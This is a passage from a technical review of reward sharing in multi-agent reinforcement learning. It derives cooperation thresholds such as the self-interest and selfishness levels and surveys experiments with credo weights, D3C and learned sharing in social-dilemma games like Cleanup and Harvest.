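Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of the stag hunt, so even a small prosocial weight can help agents reach it. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection stays dominant until the agents share enough of their rewards. Willis and colleagues measure this threshold with the self-interest level, s*, which is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation is still every agent's best choice whatever the others do. The lower s* is, the more agents have to share.

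### Thresholds in two-player games

An agent with retained share s gives its own game reward a weight of s and its partner's a weight of 1 − s. In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3, because both players earn 3. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 4s, because the agent earns 4 and the partner nothing, so cooperation is at least as good if s ≤ 3/4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4(1 − s) and defecting is worth 1, which again gives s ≤ 3/4. So s* is 3/4, and each agent must give the other a quarter of its reward. At exactly 3/4 the agents are indifferent, and below it they strictly prefer to cooperate. The formal definition requires a strict preference, but Willis and colleagues report the point of indifference as s* in their examples.

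The same steps work for any payoffs with T > S and give two limits:

s ≤ (R − S)/(T − S) and s ≤ (T − P)/(T − S).

The left limit is below 1 only if T > R, so it measures how much sharing the agents need to overcome greed. The right limit is below 1 only if P > S, so it does the same for fear. The smaller limit is s*.

| Game | R, S, T, P | Limit from greed | Limit from fear | s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
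| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Chicken | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 2/3 | none | 2/3 |
| Stag hunt | 4, 0, 3, 1 | none | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with higher stakes | 2, −2, 4, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The value for the stag hunt matches the critical prosocial weight of 1/3 for the same payoffs, since α = 1 − s.

In the last game, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating loses 2 and gives the partner 4, whatever the partner does. The switch raises the player's training reward if 4(1 − s) > 2s, so cooperation becomes dominant once the weight on the partner exceeds 1/3. With a weight of 0.4, cooperating yields 2 rather than the 1.6 from defecting if the partner cooperates, and 0.4 rather than 0 if the partner defects. With a weight of 0.3, defecting is better in both cases, yielding 2.2 rather than 2 and 0 rather than −0.2. In general, if cooperating always lowers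 the player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, the weight on the partner has to exceed c/(b + c).

Adding a constant to every payoff or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves s* unchanged. Repeating the game a known number of times also leaves it unchanged, because backward induction from the last round still applies.

### Larger groups and the floor of 1/n

In a group of n agents with equal sharing, an agent holds a stake of only (1 − s)/(n − 1) in each of the others. If cooperating costs it c and brings the others b in total, it cooperates when b(1 − s)/(n − 1) ≥ cs, which gives

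s* = b/(b + c(n − 1)).

With b = 3 and c = 1, s* is 3/4 for two agents, 3/5 for three, 1/3 for seven and about 0.09 for thirty. For any group size, an agent's own reward at s* counts b/c times as much as each other agent's, or three times as much here. The retained share falls as the group grows because the agent must give weight to the rewards of more agents.

In a group of n agents, s* is never below 1/n. At s = 1/n, all agents receive the same team reward, so each prefers whatever raises the total. Under Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, every switch to cooperation raises the total, so cooperation is dominant for everyone at this level of sharing.

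The floor does not apply to games outside their definition. In the earlier stag hunt with g = −4, where a lone hunter lowers the pair's total, the limit from fear is 0, so even a full team reward does not make hunting dominant.

### Sharing with the right agents

Equal sharing wastes part of the reward if an agent gives some of it to agents who can't affect what it earns. Willis and colleagues show this with two three-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In both, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator creates a benefit of 3. In the symmetrical version, the other two players get 1.5 each. In the cyclical version, the whole 3 goes to the next player, so agent 1 benefits agent 2, agent 2 benefits agent 3, and agent 3 benefits agent 1.

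Under equal sharing, s* is 3/5 in both games. Willis and colleagues then let each agent choose how much reward to pass to each of the others. Among the matrices that make cooperation dominant, they look for the one that maximizes the smallest share any agent keeps of its own reward. They call this share the general self-interest level, g*. It is also 3/5 in the symmetrical game, but it is 3/4 in the cyclical one, where each agent needs to share reward only with the one agent whose cooperation it depends on.

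Because each row of their transfer matrix T lists what a player gives away, W is T with rows and columns swapped. For the cyclical game, the best W is:

| | Agent 1's game reward | Agent 2's game reward | Agent 3's game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's training reward | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Agent 2's training reward | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Agent 3's training reward | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

When all three cooperate, each has a game reward and a training reward of 3. If agent 1 defects, the game rewards become (4, 0, 3), and its training reward is still 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 0 = 3, so it gains nothing, as expected at the threshold. The correct formula for the training rewards is r′ = Tᵀr, which is the same as r′ = Wr. The paper prints it as r′ = Tr, without swapping the rows and columns of T. Under the printed formula, agent 1 would have a stake in agent 3, whose reward it can't affect, and defecting would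 raise its training reward to 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 3 = 3.75.

Targeting particular co-players can't help in the symmetrical game because a cooperator benefits both co-players equally. An agent that keeps 3/5 of its reward needs stakes totaling 2/5 in the other two agents' rewards, split in any way. Each agent could pass its whole 2/5 to a single partner, as long as every agent receives 2/5 from someone.

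Willis and colleagues worked out both levels for larger networks. The table uses the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Who benefits when an agent cooperates | s*, equal sharing | g*, targeted sharing |
|---|---|---|
| One other agent | 3/(n + 2) | 3/4 |
| All the others equally | 3/(n + 2) | 3/(n + 2) |
| Everyone on a ring, with the effect halving at each step | 3/(n + 2) | falls toward 3/7 |
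| A central "tycoon", whose own cooperation benefits all the others | 3/(n + 2) | 3/(n + 2) |

On the ring, each agent has to share reward only with its two immediate neighbors. A stake in its neighbors' rewards is enough to make an agent cooperate, and agents further away benefit without sharing any of their reward with it. By contrast, the tycoon alone benefits when any other agent cooperates, so it has to share its own reward with all n − 1 of them, and the share it keeps shrinks as the group grows.

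### Finding the best matrix

For games without such a regular structure, a computer can find g* with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The method applies because the game's payoffs are fixed numbers, which makes each training reward a linear function of the weights. In terms of W, the program maximizes a number z under four conditions:

- every agent's weight on its own reward, Wᵢᵢ, is at least z;
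- every weight lies between 0 and 1;
- every column of W sums to one, so that agents pass on exactly what they earned;
- for every agent and every combination of the others' choices, cooperating gives the agent at least as much training reward as defecting.

The largest possible z is g*. The last condition produces n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ inequalities, which is 12 for three agents and over a million for seventeen. On a laptop, Willis and colleagues solved an eight-player game in 0.02 seconds and a seventeen-player game in 86 seconds, and the time roughly tripled with each added player. Writing down the payoffs of a thirty-player game would take about 30 billion numbers.

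They also tried the program on a three-player game with irregular payoffs, where s* is 0.364 and g* is 0.487. Under equal sharing, the limit comes from agent 1's temptation to defect. When agent 2 cooperates and agent 3 defects, agent 1 loses 7 by cooperating and the others gain 4 each, so agent 1 cooperates only if 4(1 − s) ≥ 7s, which gives s* = 4/11. Targeted sharing lets the others pass more of their rewards to agent 1, and the limit then comes from how much of its own reward agent 1 must pass to them. When everyone else cooperates, agent 2 loses 3 by cooperating and agent 1 gains 7, while agent 3 loses 5 by cooperating and agent 1 gains 8. Nobody else gains in either case. If every agent keeps a share z, agent 1 must pass at least 3z/7 to agent 2 and 5z/8 to agent 3. Together with the z it keeps, these shares add up to one at z = 56/115, or about 0.487.

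The condition on the columns of W is necessary only for a contract. An agent's preferences depend on the ratios between the weights in its row, so in the cyclical game, a designer who changes only the training rewards could keep agent 1's weight on its own reward at 1 and add a weight of 1/3 on agent 2's reward.

A contract also raises questions of fairness that g* leaves open. Suppose one player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are three times the other's. To make cooperation dominant for both, the richer player can keep at most half its reward. The partner needs only 1/18 of the richer player's reward as an incentive, but the richer player would be tempted to defect if it kept the remaining 4/9. If the partner gets the 4/9 as well, both end up with 6, although mutual cooperation originally gave them 9 and 3. Willis and colleagues suggest giving such surpluses to a neutral party that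 divides them among those who cooperated.

Some agents also won't want to sign a contract. In the game of chicken, a player who expects its partner to cooperate anyway can defect and earn 4, so it would expect to earn less by signing a contract that leads to mutual cooperation and a reward of 3.

### A weaker test: making cooperation an equilibrium

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, proposed an earlier measure with a weaker requirement. They add λ times the group's total reward to each player's own reward (λ is written α in their paper). The selfishness level is the smallest λ at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium. Cooperation has to be each player's best choice when the others cooperate, but not necessarily when they defect.

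To calculate the level, Apt and Schäfer consider a player who abandons the best outcome, and divide the player's gain by the group's loss. They call this ratio the appeal factor. If only one outcome has the highest total, the selfishness level is the largest appeal factor among the deviations that benefit a player. In a two-player social dilemma with T > R, it is

λ = (T − R)/(2R − T − S).

For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, the selfishness level λ is 1/2. Each agent then weights its own reward by 1.5 and its partner's by 0.5, the same three-to-one ratio as at s* = 3/4. The two measures also agree for chicken, where λ is 1 and the ratio is two to one. They differ for the stag hunt, where λ is 0 because joint hunting is already an equilibrium, but selfish learners often fail to reach it.

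A prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt when agents share enough reward to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium but not enough to make cooperation dominant. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) proved in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* that this happens when P > T − R, for payoffs with S = 0. For example, if P rises from 1 to 1.5 in the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium at s = 3/4, but an agent facing a defector still prefers to defect, because cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 1.5. Cooperation becomes dominant only when s falls to 5/8. Between the two values of s, the outcome depends on the basins of attraction, as in any stag hunt.

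Several equilibria can also tie for the highest total. Willis and colleagues give a variant of their symmetrical game in which every agent loses 1 point if all three choose the same action. The total is then highest when exactly one agent defects. With s = 3/5, all three such outcomes are equilibria, so the game passes Apt and Schäfer's test, but equal sharing gives the agents no way to settle who should defect. An unequal matrix can settle this, but each agent then keeps only 3/11 of its own reward.

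Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, still use the weaker test, but apply it to the logarithms of the payoffs, which gives extra importance to the player who earns least. If an agent's own log payoff has a weight of 1, its partner's needs a weight of (log T − log R)/(log R − log S). For a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, this is about 0.26, compared with 0.5 without logarithms, because exploiting a partner leaves that partner with so little. The level for a stag hunt is again 0.

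In Apt and Schäfer's n-player prisoner's dilemma, the selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), which falls as players join. This seems to contradict the results of Willis and colleagues, but the level falls because a cooperator gives b to every other player, so each newcomer adds to the benefit. Converted to a retained share, the level is b/(b + c) at any group size. In Apt and Schäfer's public goods game, a central fund multiplies all contributions by a fixed factor m and divides the result equally. The selfishness level then rises with the number of players, and the equivalent retained share is m/n. If m is 2, players can keep half of their rewards in a group of four but only 2% in a group of 100.

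For some games, including a standard model of the tragedy of the commons, the selfishness level is infinite. Suppose two farmers each choose how much of a pasture to use, x₁ and x₂, and earn xᵢ(1 − x₁ − x₂). Their total is highest, at 0.25, when each uses a quarter. A farmer who then uses 0.01 more gains 0.0024, while the total falls by only 0.0001, so the appeal factor is 24. For an increase of 0.001 it is 249, and it grows without limit as the increase shrinks. Only a full team reward therefore produces exactly the best outcome, but much less sharing gets close to it. At equilibrium, selfish farmers reach 89% of the best total, those who keep three quarters of their rewards reach 96%, and those who keep 60% reach 99%.

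### Estimating the level in Markov games

As the farmers show, partial cooperation can require less sharing than full cooperation. In another example, from Willis and colleagues' 2025 paper on Markov games, four players contribute to a fund that triples contributions up to a certain amount and doubles anything above it. Players who keep between 1/2 and 3/4 of their rewards contribute up to that amount, and those who keep less than 1/2 contribute everything.

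A Markov game has no list of policies from which to calculate such thresholds, so Willis and colleagues estimate s* from training. They treat agents as fully cooperative if their total reward is at least as large as that of agents trained on a team reward, and look for the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while still meeting this standard. They start training from already selfish policies to be reasonably sure that learning can end only in cooperation.

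The experiments used seven agents in Commons Harvest and Clean Up and five in a third Melting Pot game, Externality Mushrooms. Each agent had its own neural network and learned by proximal policy optimization. Willis and colleagues started with a single selfish agent and added others one at a time. They then lowered s in stages. In the first, an agent's own reward counted 20 times as much as each other agent's, and in the last, all rewards counted equally. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 time steps, and they ran the whole procedure with five random seeds.

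The table gives the average total rewards that Willis and colleagues list for the shares around the threshold.

| Own reward to each other agent's | Retained share s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 1 | 0.45 | 208 | – |
| 3 : 1 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 5 : 2 | 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 5 : 3 | 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 4 : 3 | 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

They used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one control, to find which shares did significantly worse than the share with the highest average. The estimate of s* is the largest share that did not do significantly worse. In Commons Harvest, 0.29 did best and 0.33 was significantly worse, so s* is between 0.29 and 0.33. In Clean Up, 0.25 did best and 0.29 was significantly worse, so s* is between 0.25 and 0.29. An agent's own apple can therefore count about two to three times as much as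 anyone else's.

The result for Commons Harvest is fairly clear, since the average total nearly doubles between shares of 0.33 and 0.29, and the standard deviation across seeds drops from 171 to 45. The estimate for Clean Up depends on the significance threshold. Willis and colleagues used 0.1, and the p-value for a share of 0.29 was 0.06. The more common threshold of 0.05 would have moved the estimate up to the same range as for Commons Harvest. In both games, agents had also trained longer by the time they reached the lower shares, which may explain part of the improvement.

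Sharing rewards changed the division of labor in one recorded Clean Up run. Before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when apples stopped growing. Afterward, one agent cleaned full time, picked no apples, and got all its reward from its share of the others' rewards.

The estimates describe what these learners can achieve, which may fall short of the best possible play. In Commons Harvest, even the cooperative groups collected less than a single agent collected alone. With a team reward, all seven agents would have earned more if one had harvested while the other six stood idle.

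The amount of sharing needed can change with the learner and the map. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of similar games built for fast training, includes three layouts of Harvest. Agents did well at a sharing ratio of 0.75 in two of them but needed a fully common reward in the open layout, where restraint is harder. Roesch and colleagues also found that adding 100 times the group's total reward to each agent's own noticeably improved results in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent then weights its own reward at 101 and every other agent's at 100, which is practically a team reward, so the result is weak evidence about the minimum sharing needed.

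### Why sharing did not help in Externality Mushrooms

In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2 points, split among all the agents, and a blue one gives 3, split among all except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. When Willis and colleagues lowered s, the total reward fell slightly, even though the game looks like a social dilemma because, with five agents, eating a green mushroom gives the eater only 0.4 points.

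They looked for the reason by mixing cooperative and defecting policies in different proportions. In Commons Harvest, each additional cooperator raised the group's total, but an agent always earned more by defecting. Clean Up also met their definition of a dilemma. Its total jumped when a second agent cooperated, because it takes two agents to clean the river faster than it gets dirty. Externality Mushrooms did not meet the definition, because the total was highest with one defector. Agents in this game also generally earned more by cooperating.

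An agent benefits from cooperating in this game because eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow. Eating green mushrooms gives it little reward immediately, but it benefits later when the others eat the new ones. Agents trained directly in the five-player game did not learn this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that began training alone learned to eat green mushrooms, because a green one is worth 2 points to a single agent and a red one only 1, and they kept eating them as others joined. The selfish starting policies were therefore already cooperative, so there was no conflict for reward sharing to remove. Willis and colleagues suggest that sharing rewards made the best selfish strategy harder to learn.

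*SocialJax* classifies its version of Mushrooms as a game with fear, in which agents prefer to defect if some of the others do. Its defectors were trained on individual rewards and its cooperators on a common reward, whereas Willis and colleagues used selfish agents that had started alone as their cooperators. Whether a Markov game counts as a social dilemma can therefore depend on which policies represent cooperation and defection.

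### Training at s* compared with a team reward

To check the estimates, Willis and colleagues trained new groups in Commons Harvest and Clean Up. The agents started from policies learned alone, so they knew the game but had never played with others. Groups without sharing did not learn to cooperate. Groups trained at s* and groups with a full team reward did, and those at s* earned the most in both games. Groups with a retained share slightly above s* also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. This is consistent with the estimates, because learning to cooperate from policies learned alone is easier than escaping an established selfish equilibrium.

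Willis and colleagues suggest that s* does better than a full team reward because an agent that keeps more of its own reward can more easily tell which of its actions earned reward, and has less reason to become a lazy agent that relies on the others' work. Their experiment measured total rewards and did not test either effect. In the earlier runs with falling s, totals were also lower just below s* than at s*, but not significantly (p-values between 0.17 and 0.27). The evidence for choosing s* over a full team reward is therefore five seeds in each of two games.

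## Choosing the weights: self, team and everyone

Equal sharing gives every other agent the same weight. When agents belong to teams, a designer can also favor teammates over outsiders. Radke and colleagues describe the choice with three weights that add up to one, which they call an agent's credo:

r′ᵢ = ψ × (own game reward) + φ × (team average) + ω × (population average)

Both averages include the agent's own reward, so in a population of n agents with teams of m, that reward has weight ψ + φ/m + ω/n in W. A teammate's reward has weight φ/m + ω/n, and an outsider's has ω/n. If all agents have the same credo and all teams are the same size, the columns of W sum to one.

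### When cooperation pays in the prisoner's dilemma

Radke and colleagues analyze the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays c to give its partner b. The partner is a teammate with probability v, and the agent doesn't know in advance which kind of partner it will meet. Switching from defection to cooperation changes each part of the agent's training reward as follows:

- Its own reward falls by c.
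- The population average, which the analysis takes over just the two players, rises by (b − c)/2.
- The team average rises by (b − c)/2 if the partner is a teammate. Otherwise only the agent's own loss of c counts. The expected change is v(b − c)/2 − (1 − v)c, which simplifies to v(b + c)/2 − c.

Weighting the three changes and requiring the sum to be at least zero gives the condition for cooperation:

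φ(v(b + c)/2 − c) + ω(b − c)/2 ≥ ψc

The inequality does not depend on the partner's strategy, so cooperation is dominant when the inequality is strict. The paper's appendix derives the same condition, but its last steps rescale only the team term and not the other two. The main text therefore gives the team term as φ(v − 2c/(b + c)). This can't be right, because doubling both b and c would double the other terms and leave this one unchanged.

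The error matters for some credos. For example, suppose b = 5, c = 1 and v = 0.5, and an agent puts 0.2 of its weight on itself and 0.8 on its team. The left side of the correct condition is 0.8 × (0.5 × 3 − 1) = 0.4, and the right side is 0.2, so cooperation pays. The printed version gives about 0.13 on the left and so predicts defection. With no weight on the population, cooperation pays up to a self-weight of ψ = 1/3, but the printed condition gives a limit of 1/7.

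### Teams in the repeated dilemma

Radke and colleagues divided 25 deep Q-learning agents into five teams of five. In each of a million episodes, every agent played one round against a random partner. It could see which team the partner belonged to, but not the partner's identity or past behavior. The researchers fixed b at 5 and varied c (1, 2 and 3) and v (0.06, 0.2 and 0.5). For each of the nine combinations, they tested all 21 credos whose weights are multiples of 0.2, with five random seeds each.

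With c = 1 and v = 0.2, purely selfish agents quickly learned to defect against everyone, and agents trained only on the population's average reward learned to cooperate with everyone. Agents trained only on their team's average reward cooperated with teammates, as expected, but almost all also cooperated with outsiders. Purely team-focused agents learned to cooperate in five of the nine settings, although the analysis predicts cooperation in only one.

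The analysis applies only loosely to these results because the trained agents could tell teammates from outsiders and their rewards were averaged over five or 25 agents instead of two. With b = 5 and c = 1, a purely team-focused agent on a team of five gains (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8 in training reward by cooperating with a teammate and loses 1/5 = 0.2 by cooperating with an outsider. Outsiders can't reciprocate because they never learn who helped them. Agents that cooperated with outsiders were therefore acting against their training reward. Radke and colleagues suggest they did so because team rewards vary less and games with teammates strongly reinforce cooperation in general. If so, cooperation with outsiders depends on imperfect learning, and agents that better distinguished outsiders from teammates might cooperate only with teammates.

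When agents put 0.2 on themselves and c was 1, they cooperated more if most of the remaining weight was on the team than if it was on the population. Group size explains this result too, because one act of cooperation changes the average more in a smaller group. With 0.8 on the population average, cooperating lowers an agent's weighted reward by 0.2 through its own reward and raises it by only 0.8 × 4/25, or about 0.13, through the average. With 0.8 on the team average, cooperating with a teammate still lowers it by 0.2 but raises it by 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64.

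Radke's doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems* (2023), reports a similar experiment with 30 agents that shared rewards only within their teams. When b was 5 or 10, the agents earned about as much as one team of 30 however they were divided into teams, and only agents without teams earned less.

### Division of labor in Cleanup

In the dilemma, everyone cooperating is the best possible outcome, so partial sharing can at most match full sharing. In Cleanup, the agents also have to learn who should clean and who should pick apples. Radke and colleagues trained six agents, in three teams of two, with proximal policy optimization. They tested the same 21 credos with eight random seeds each, for 160 million time steps.

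Selfish agents earned the least, but agents that shared a team reward across the whole population still earned far less than the best group. The table lists the average reward per agent per episode for four credos and the weights each credo implies.

| Credo (ψ, φ, ω) | Weight on own apple | On a teammate's | On an outsider's | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
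| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |

Two kinds of credo beat full sharing by at least 30%. One put a large weight on the population and a small weight on the agent itself, and earned 33% more. The other put most of the weight on the team. The team weight φ was either 1, 0.8 with the rest on the agent or the population, or 0.6 with 0.2 on each of them.

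The difference came from how the agents divided the work. Under full sharing, four agents typically cleaned and two picked apples. The cleaners received a sixth of the reward for every apple, whoever picked it, and this steady reward gave them little reason to try anything else. The incentives favored a better division, which would have raised everyone's training reward, but the agents had settled on a local optimum, an arrangement that no small change improves. With ψ = 0.2, an apple was worth two and a half times as much to the agent that picked it as to any other. Two of the cleaners switched to picking, and the remaining two kept the river clean enough for all six.

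A high team weight produced the same division in a different way. With a team weight of 0.8, two of the three teams each split into a cleaner and a picker, and the cleaner got its reward from its share of the partner's apples. With a weight of 0.6, only one team split this way. An agent on another team divided its time between cleaning and picking, so the river got less cleaning and fewer apples grew.

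These accounts come from single runs that Radke and colleagues chose as typical. In them, each of the four pickers collected about 600 apples, which would mean an average of 400 per agent, well above the table's averages of about 300. The runs are therefore better evidence of who did which job than of how much the groups collected. Both kinds of credo also scored high on equality, but the measure used training rewards, which sharing makes more equal even though a full-time cleaner still has a game reward of zero.

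The result for ψ = 0.2 and ω = 0.8 has some independent support, because these weights are close to the self-interest level that Willis and colleagues estimated for Clean Up.

Teammates can also help an agent discover useful work that earns nothing directly. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two locations. Visiting the first earns no reward but makes a reward r available at the second. In a team of n, an agent visiting the first location still receives at least r/n if a teammate happens to collect a reward at the same moment, so it starts to value the visit. Such coincidences become more likely as the team grows, but each gives the agent a smaller share, and it becomes harder to tell which actions earned the shared reward, so a medium-sized team may learn best. In Radke's thesis, six Cleanup agents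 earned more in two teams of three or three teams of two than as a single team or as six individuals.

### Letting agents learn the weights

A search over 21 candidates found the best credo in Cleanup, but another game may need different weights. Three methods have the agents adjust the weights during training. Radke and Tilbury (2023) introduced a self-tuning version of credo in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) proposed *D3C*, short for decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) described a method for agents connected in a network in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*.

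| Method | What changes | Signal | Compared with | Rewards needed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radke and Tilbury | Each agent's three credo weights | The agent's own recent reward | Fixed full sharing and fixed team sharing | Its team and the population |
| Gemp and colleagues | How each agent splits its reward among all agents | Whether the agent's results are getting worse | No sharing and full sharing | Everyone |
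| Yi and colleagues | How each agent splits its reward among itself and its neighbors | The total reward of all agents | Fixed shares, no sharing and other learning methods | Its neighbors |

#### Self-tuning credo

Radke and Tilbury gave each agent a second learner, which adjusted the agent's credo every 96 episodes. This learner could move 0.2 from one weight to another or leave the credo unchanged, and it learned from the reward the agent had earned since the last adjustment.

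Since teammates could now have different credos, the reward formula had to change to keep the total reward constant. Each agent contributes a fraction φ of its reward to a team pool and receives a share of the pool in proportion to its φ. In a team of two where one agent has φ = 0.8 and the other has φ = 0.2, the first contributes 80% of its reward and receives 80% of the pool. The population pool works the same way with ω.

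Radke and Tilbury started six Cleanup agents at full sharing, which they knew to be a poor setting for this game. After 320 million steps, agents that tuned their own weights averaged a reward of 320, 21% more than the 264 averaged by agents that kept full sharing. Agents with all their weight fixed on the team did better than both. In one run, three agents cleaned at first, then one switched to picking apples, which left a more productive split of four pickers and two cleaners.

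Radke and Tilbury call these results preliminary. They come from four runs per method and a single starting credo. The fully sharing agents also did better than in the earlier study, and three of them cleaned instead of four. The newer study used a different software library and twice as much training, so how much full sharing hurts performance in Cleanup seems to depend partly on the implementation.

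#### D3C

In D3C, each agent controls what share of its own reward goes to each agent, including itself. These shares add up to one and form one column of W. Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward.

The method aims to reduce the price of anarchy, which measures how much a group loses through selfish play. For games with costs, it is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. In an example from Gemp and colleagues, four drivers each need 65 minutes when they split evenly between two routes. A new shortcut saves time for any driver who switches to it alone, but when all four use it, each trip takes 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

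Calculating this ratio requires knowing the worst equilibrium and the best outcome. Gemp and colleagues instead derived an upper bound that agents can estimate from their recent learning steps. Under the resulting rule, an agent keeps its weights while its results improve and changes them when its results get worse. In reinforcement learning, each agent tries a small random change to its weights for a random number of training steps. If its return falls during the trial, the agent moves its weights in the opposite direction. Agents don't need to know each other's policies, but each must broadcast its reward to all the others.

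D3C drivers came close to the 65-minute solution, and D3C agents reached the best outcome in a ten-player prisoner's dilemma. In Coins, a two-agent game where taking the other agent's coin earns 1 point and makes the other lose 2, they approached the return of agents that fully shared their rewards. But in several configurations they went back to taking each other's coins for a while, as their weights became more selfish, before cooperating again.

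In Cleanup with five agents, D3C raised both the total and the individual rewards compared with learners whose rewards were not mixed. Gemp and colleagues treated full sharing as the best possible result, which the later credo experiments contradict. Their fully sharing agents always split into three pickers and two cleaners, and the cleaners had no apples of their own. The D3C agents took turns at both jobs, and all of them earned something. In a different game, between two rival parties with two candidates each, the learned weights grouped the candidates by party, although nobody had assigned teams.

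An agent in D3C responds only to recent changes, so it can miss better solutions. Gemp and colleagues show that even two agents with fully shared rewards can settle on the worse of two local optima if they start near it. Once there, their results no longer get worse, so the rule does not lead them to change the weights.

#### Learning to Share

Yi and colleagues' agents can change their weights within an episode. Each agent has two policies. The upper one sets what fraction of the agent's reward to keep and what fraction to give to each neighbor, based on the current situation. The lower one selects actions and is trained on the mixed reward. The upper policy is trained to maximize the total reward of the whole network, which is possible because each agent's fractions add up to one, so sharing leaves the total unchanged.

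During training, agents exchange rewards and sharing weights with their neighbors, so they do not need to see the entire network. Each agent works out how a change in an incoming share would affect its expected return and sends the result to the neighbor that set the share. The lower policy takes the incoming shares as an input, so agents must keep exchanging weights after training.

Yi and colleagues tested the method in three settings, with five runs each. In a two-agent corridor game modeled on the prisoner's dilemma, one agent at first gave its entire reward to the other, which removed the incentive to defect. In the jungle game, 20 agents searched for 12 pieces of food. Eating earned 1 point, while attacking another agent earned 2 and the victim lost 4. In the third setting, each agent controlled the traffic lights at an intersection.

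| Test | No sharing | Fixed shares | Learned shares | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungle, reward per step (higher is better) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, 36 intersections (lower is better) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Traffic, part of Shenzhen (lower is better) | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.50 |

The traffic scores are the average number of red lights a vehicle waits for at each intersection. All three columns of results use the same underlying learner, and Yi and colleagues searched for the best fixed share in jungle and traffic, so the comparison is good evidence that adjusting the weights helped. Fixed shares helped little in either setting. The learned shares changed with the circumstances, and most traffic agents kept less of their own reward during the two rush hours, when a queue at one intersection was more likely to affect the next.

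QMIX, a method that trains all agents together to maximize their total reward, scored only 0.04 in jungle. Its agents learned that attacks reduce the total, but they also avoided eating most of the time. Learning the value of their combined actions may have been too difficult with 20 agents.

### Rewarding equal returns

All the training rewards so far are weighted sums, in which another agent's apple has the same value whether that agent has many apples or none. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* replaces the sum with a formula that also favors equality. For two agents with returns R₁ and R₂, agent 1 learns from

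u = (αR₁^ρ + (1 − α)R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In this formula, α is the weight on the agent's own return, the reverse of the prosocial weight elsewhere. The exponent ρ controls the concern for fairness. At ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum and ignores inequality. (The paper's text mistakenly gives this value as 0.) Lower values penalize unequal returns more, and as ρ approaches negative infinity, only the smaller return counts. The formula uses returns (the discounted rewards from the current step onward) rather than immediate rewards because two agents rarely eat an apple at the same moment.

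Suppose two Cleanup agents could either share the cleaning and pick 10 apples each, or have one clean full time while the other picks 20. With α = 0.3 and a weighted sum, the cleaner would value the unequal split at 0.7 × 20 = 14 and the equal one at 10, so it would prefer to clean full time. With ρ = 0.2, the unequal split is worth about 3.4 to the cleaner and 0.05 to the picker, so both would prefer to share the work.

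The experimenters chose α and ρ with a preliminary search instead of having the agents learn them. The search gave α = 0.3 in both test games, and ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. Each agent must see the other's rewards during training. The experimenters compared these agents with selfish agents, agents trained on the average reward, and agents with the inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues, which lowers an agent's reward when others earn more or less than it does.

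In a hard version of Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts failed, pairs with the new preference collected 0.31 apples per step. Pairs with a shared reward collected 0.18, inequity-averse pairs 0.14 and selfish pairs 0.12. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs with the new preference, in two with inequity aversion and in none with a selfish or shared reward. In further runs, giving more weight to the partner's return increased total cleaning, while lowering ρ left the total about the same but divided it more evenly.

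Specialization was a weakness here because a lone cleaner couldn't keep up with the waste in the hard version of the game. It helped in the credo experiments, where two full-time cleaners were enough for a group of six. A preference for equal returns is therefore likely to help most when everyone's work is needed.

The new preference also did best in Harvest, with 0.72 apples per step compared with 0.58 for a shared reward, but this result comes from a single random seed. These comparisons used only two agents in both games. The paper appeared online in July 2026 but carries the publication details of a 2022 conference, so the experiments are probably several years older than the online version.

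## Training with random and uncertain reward weights

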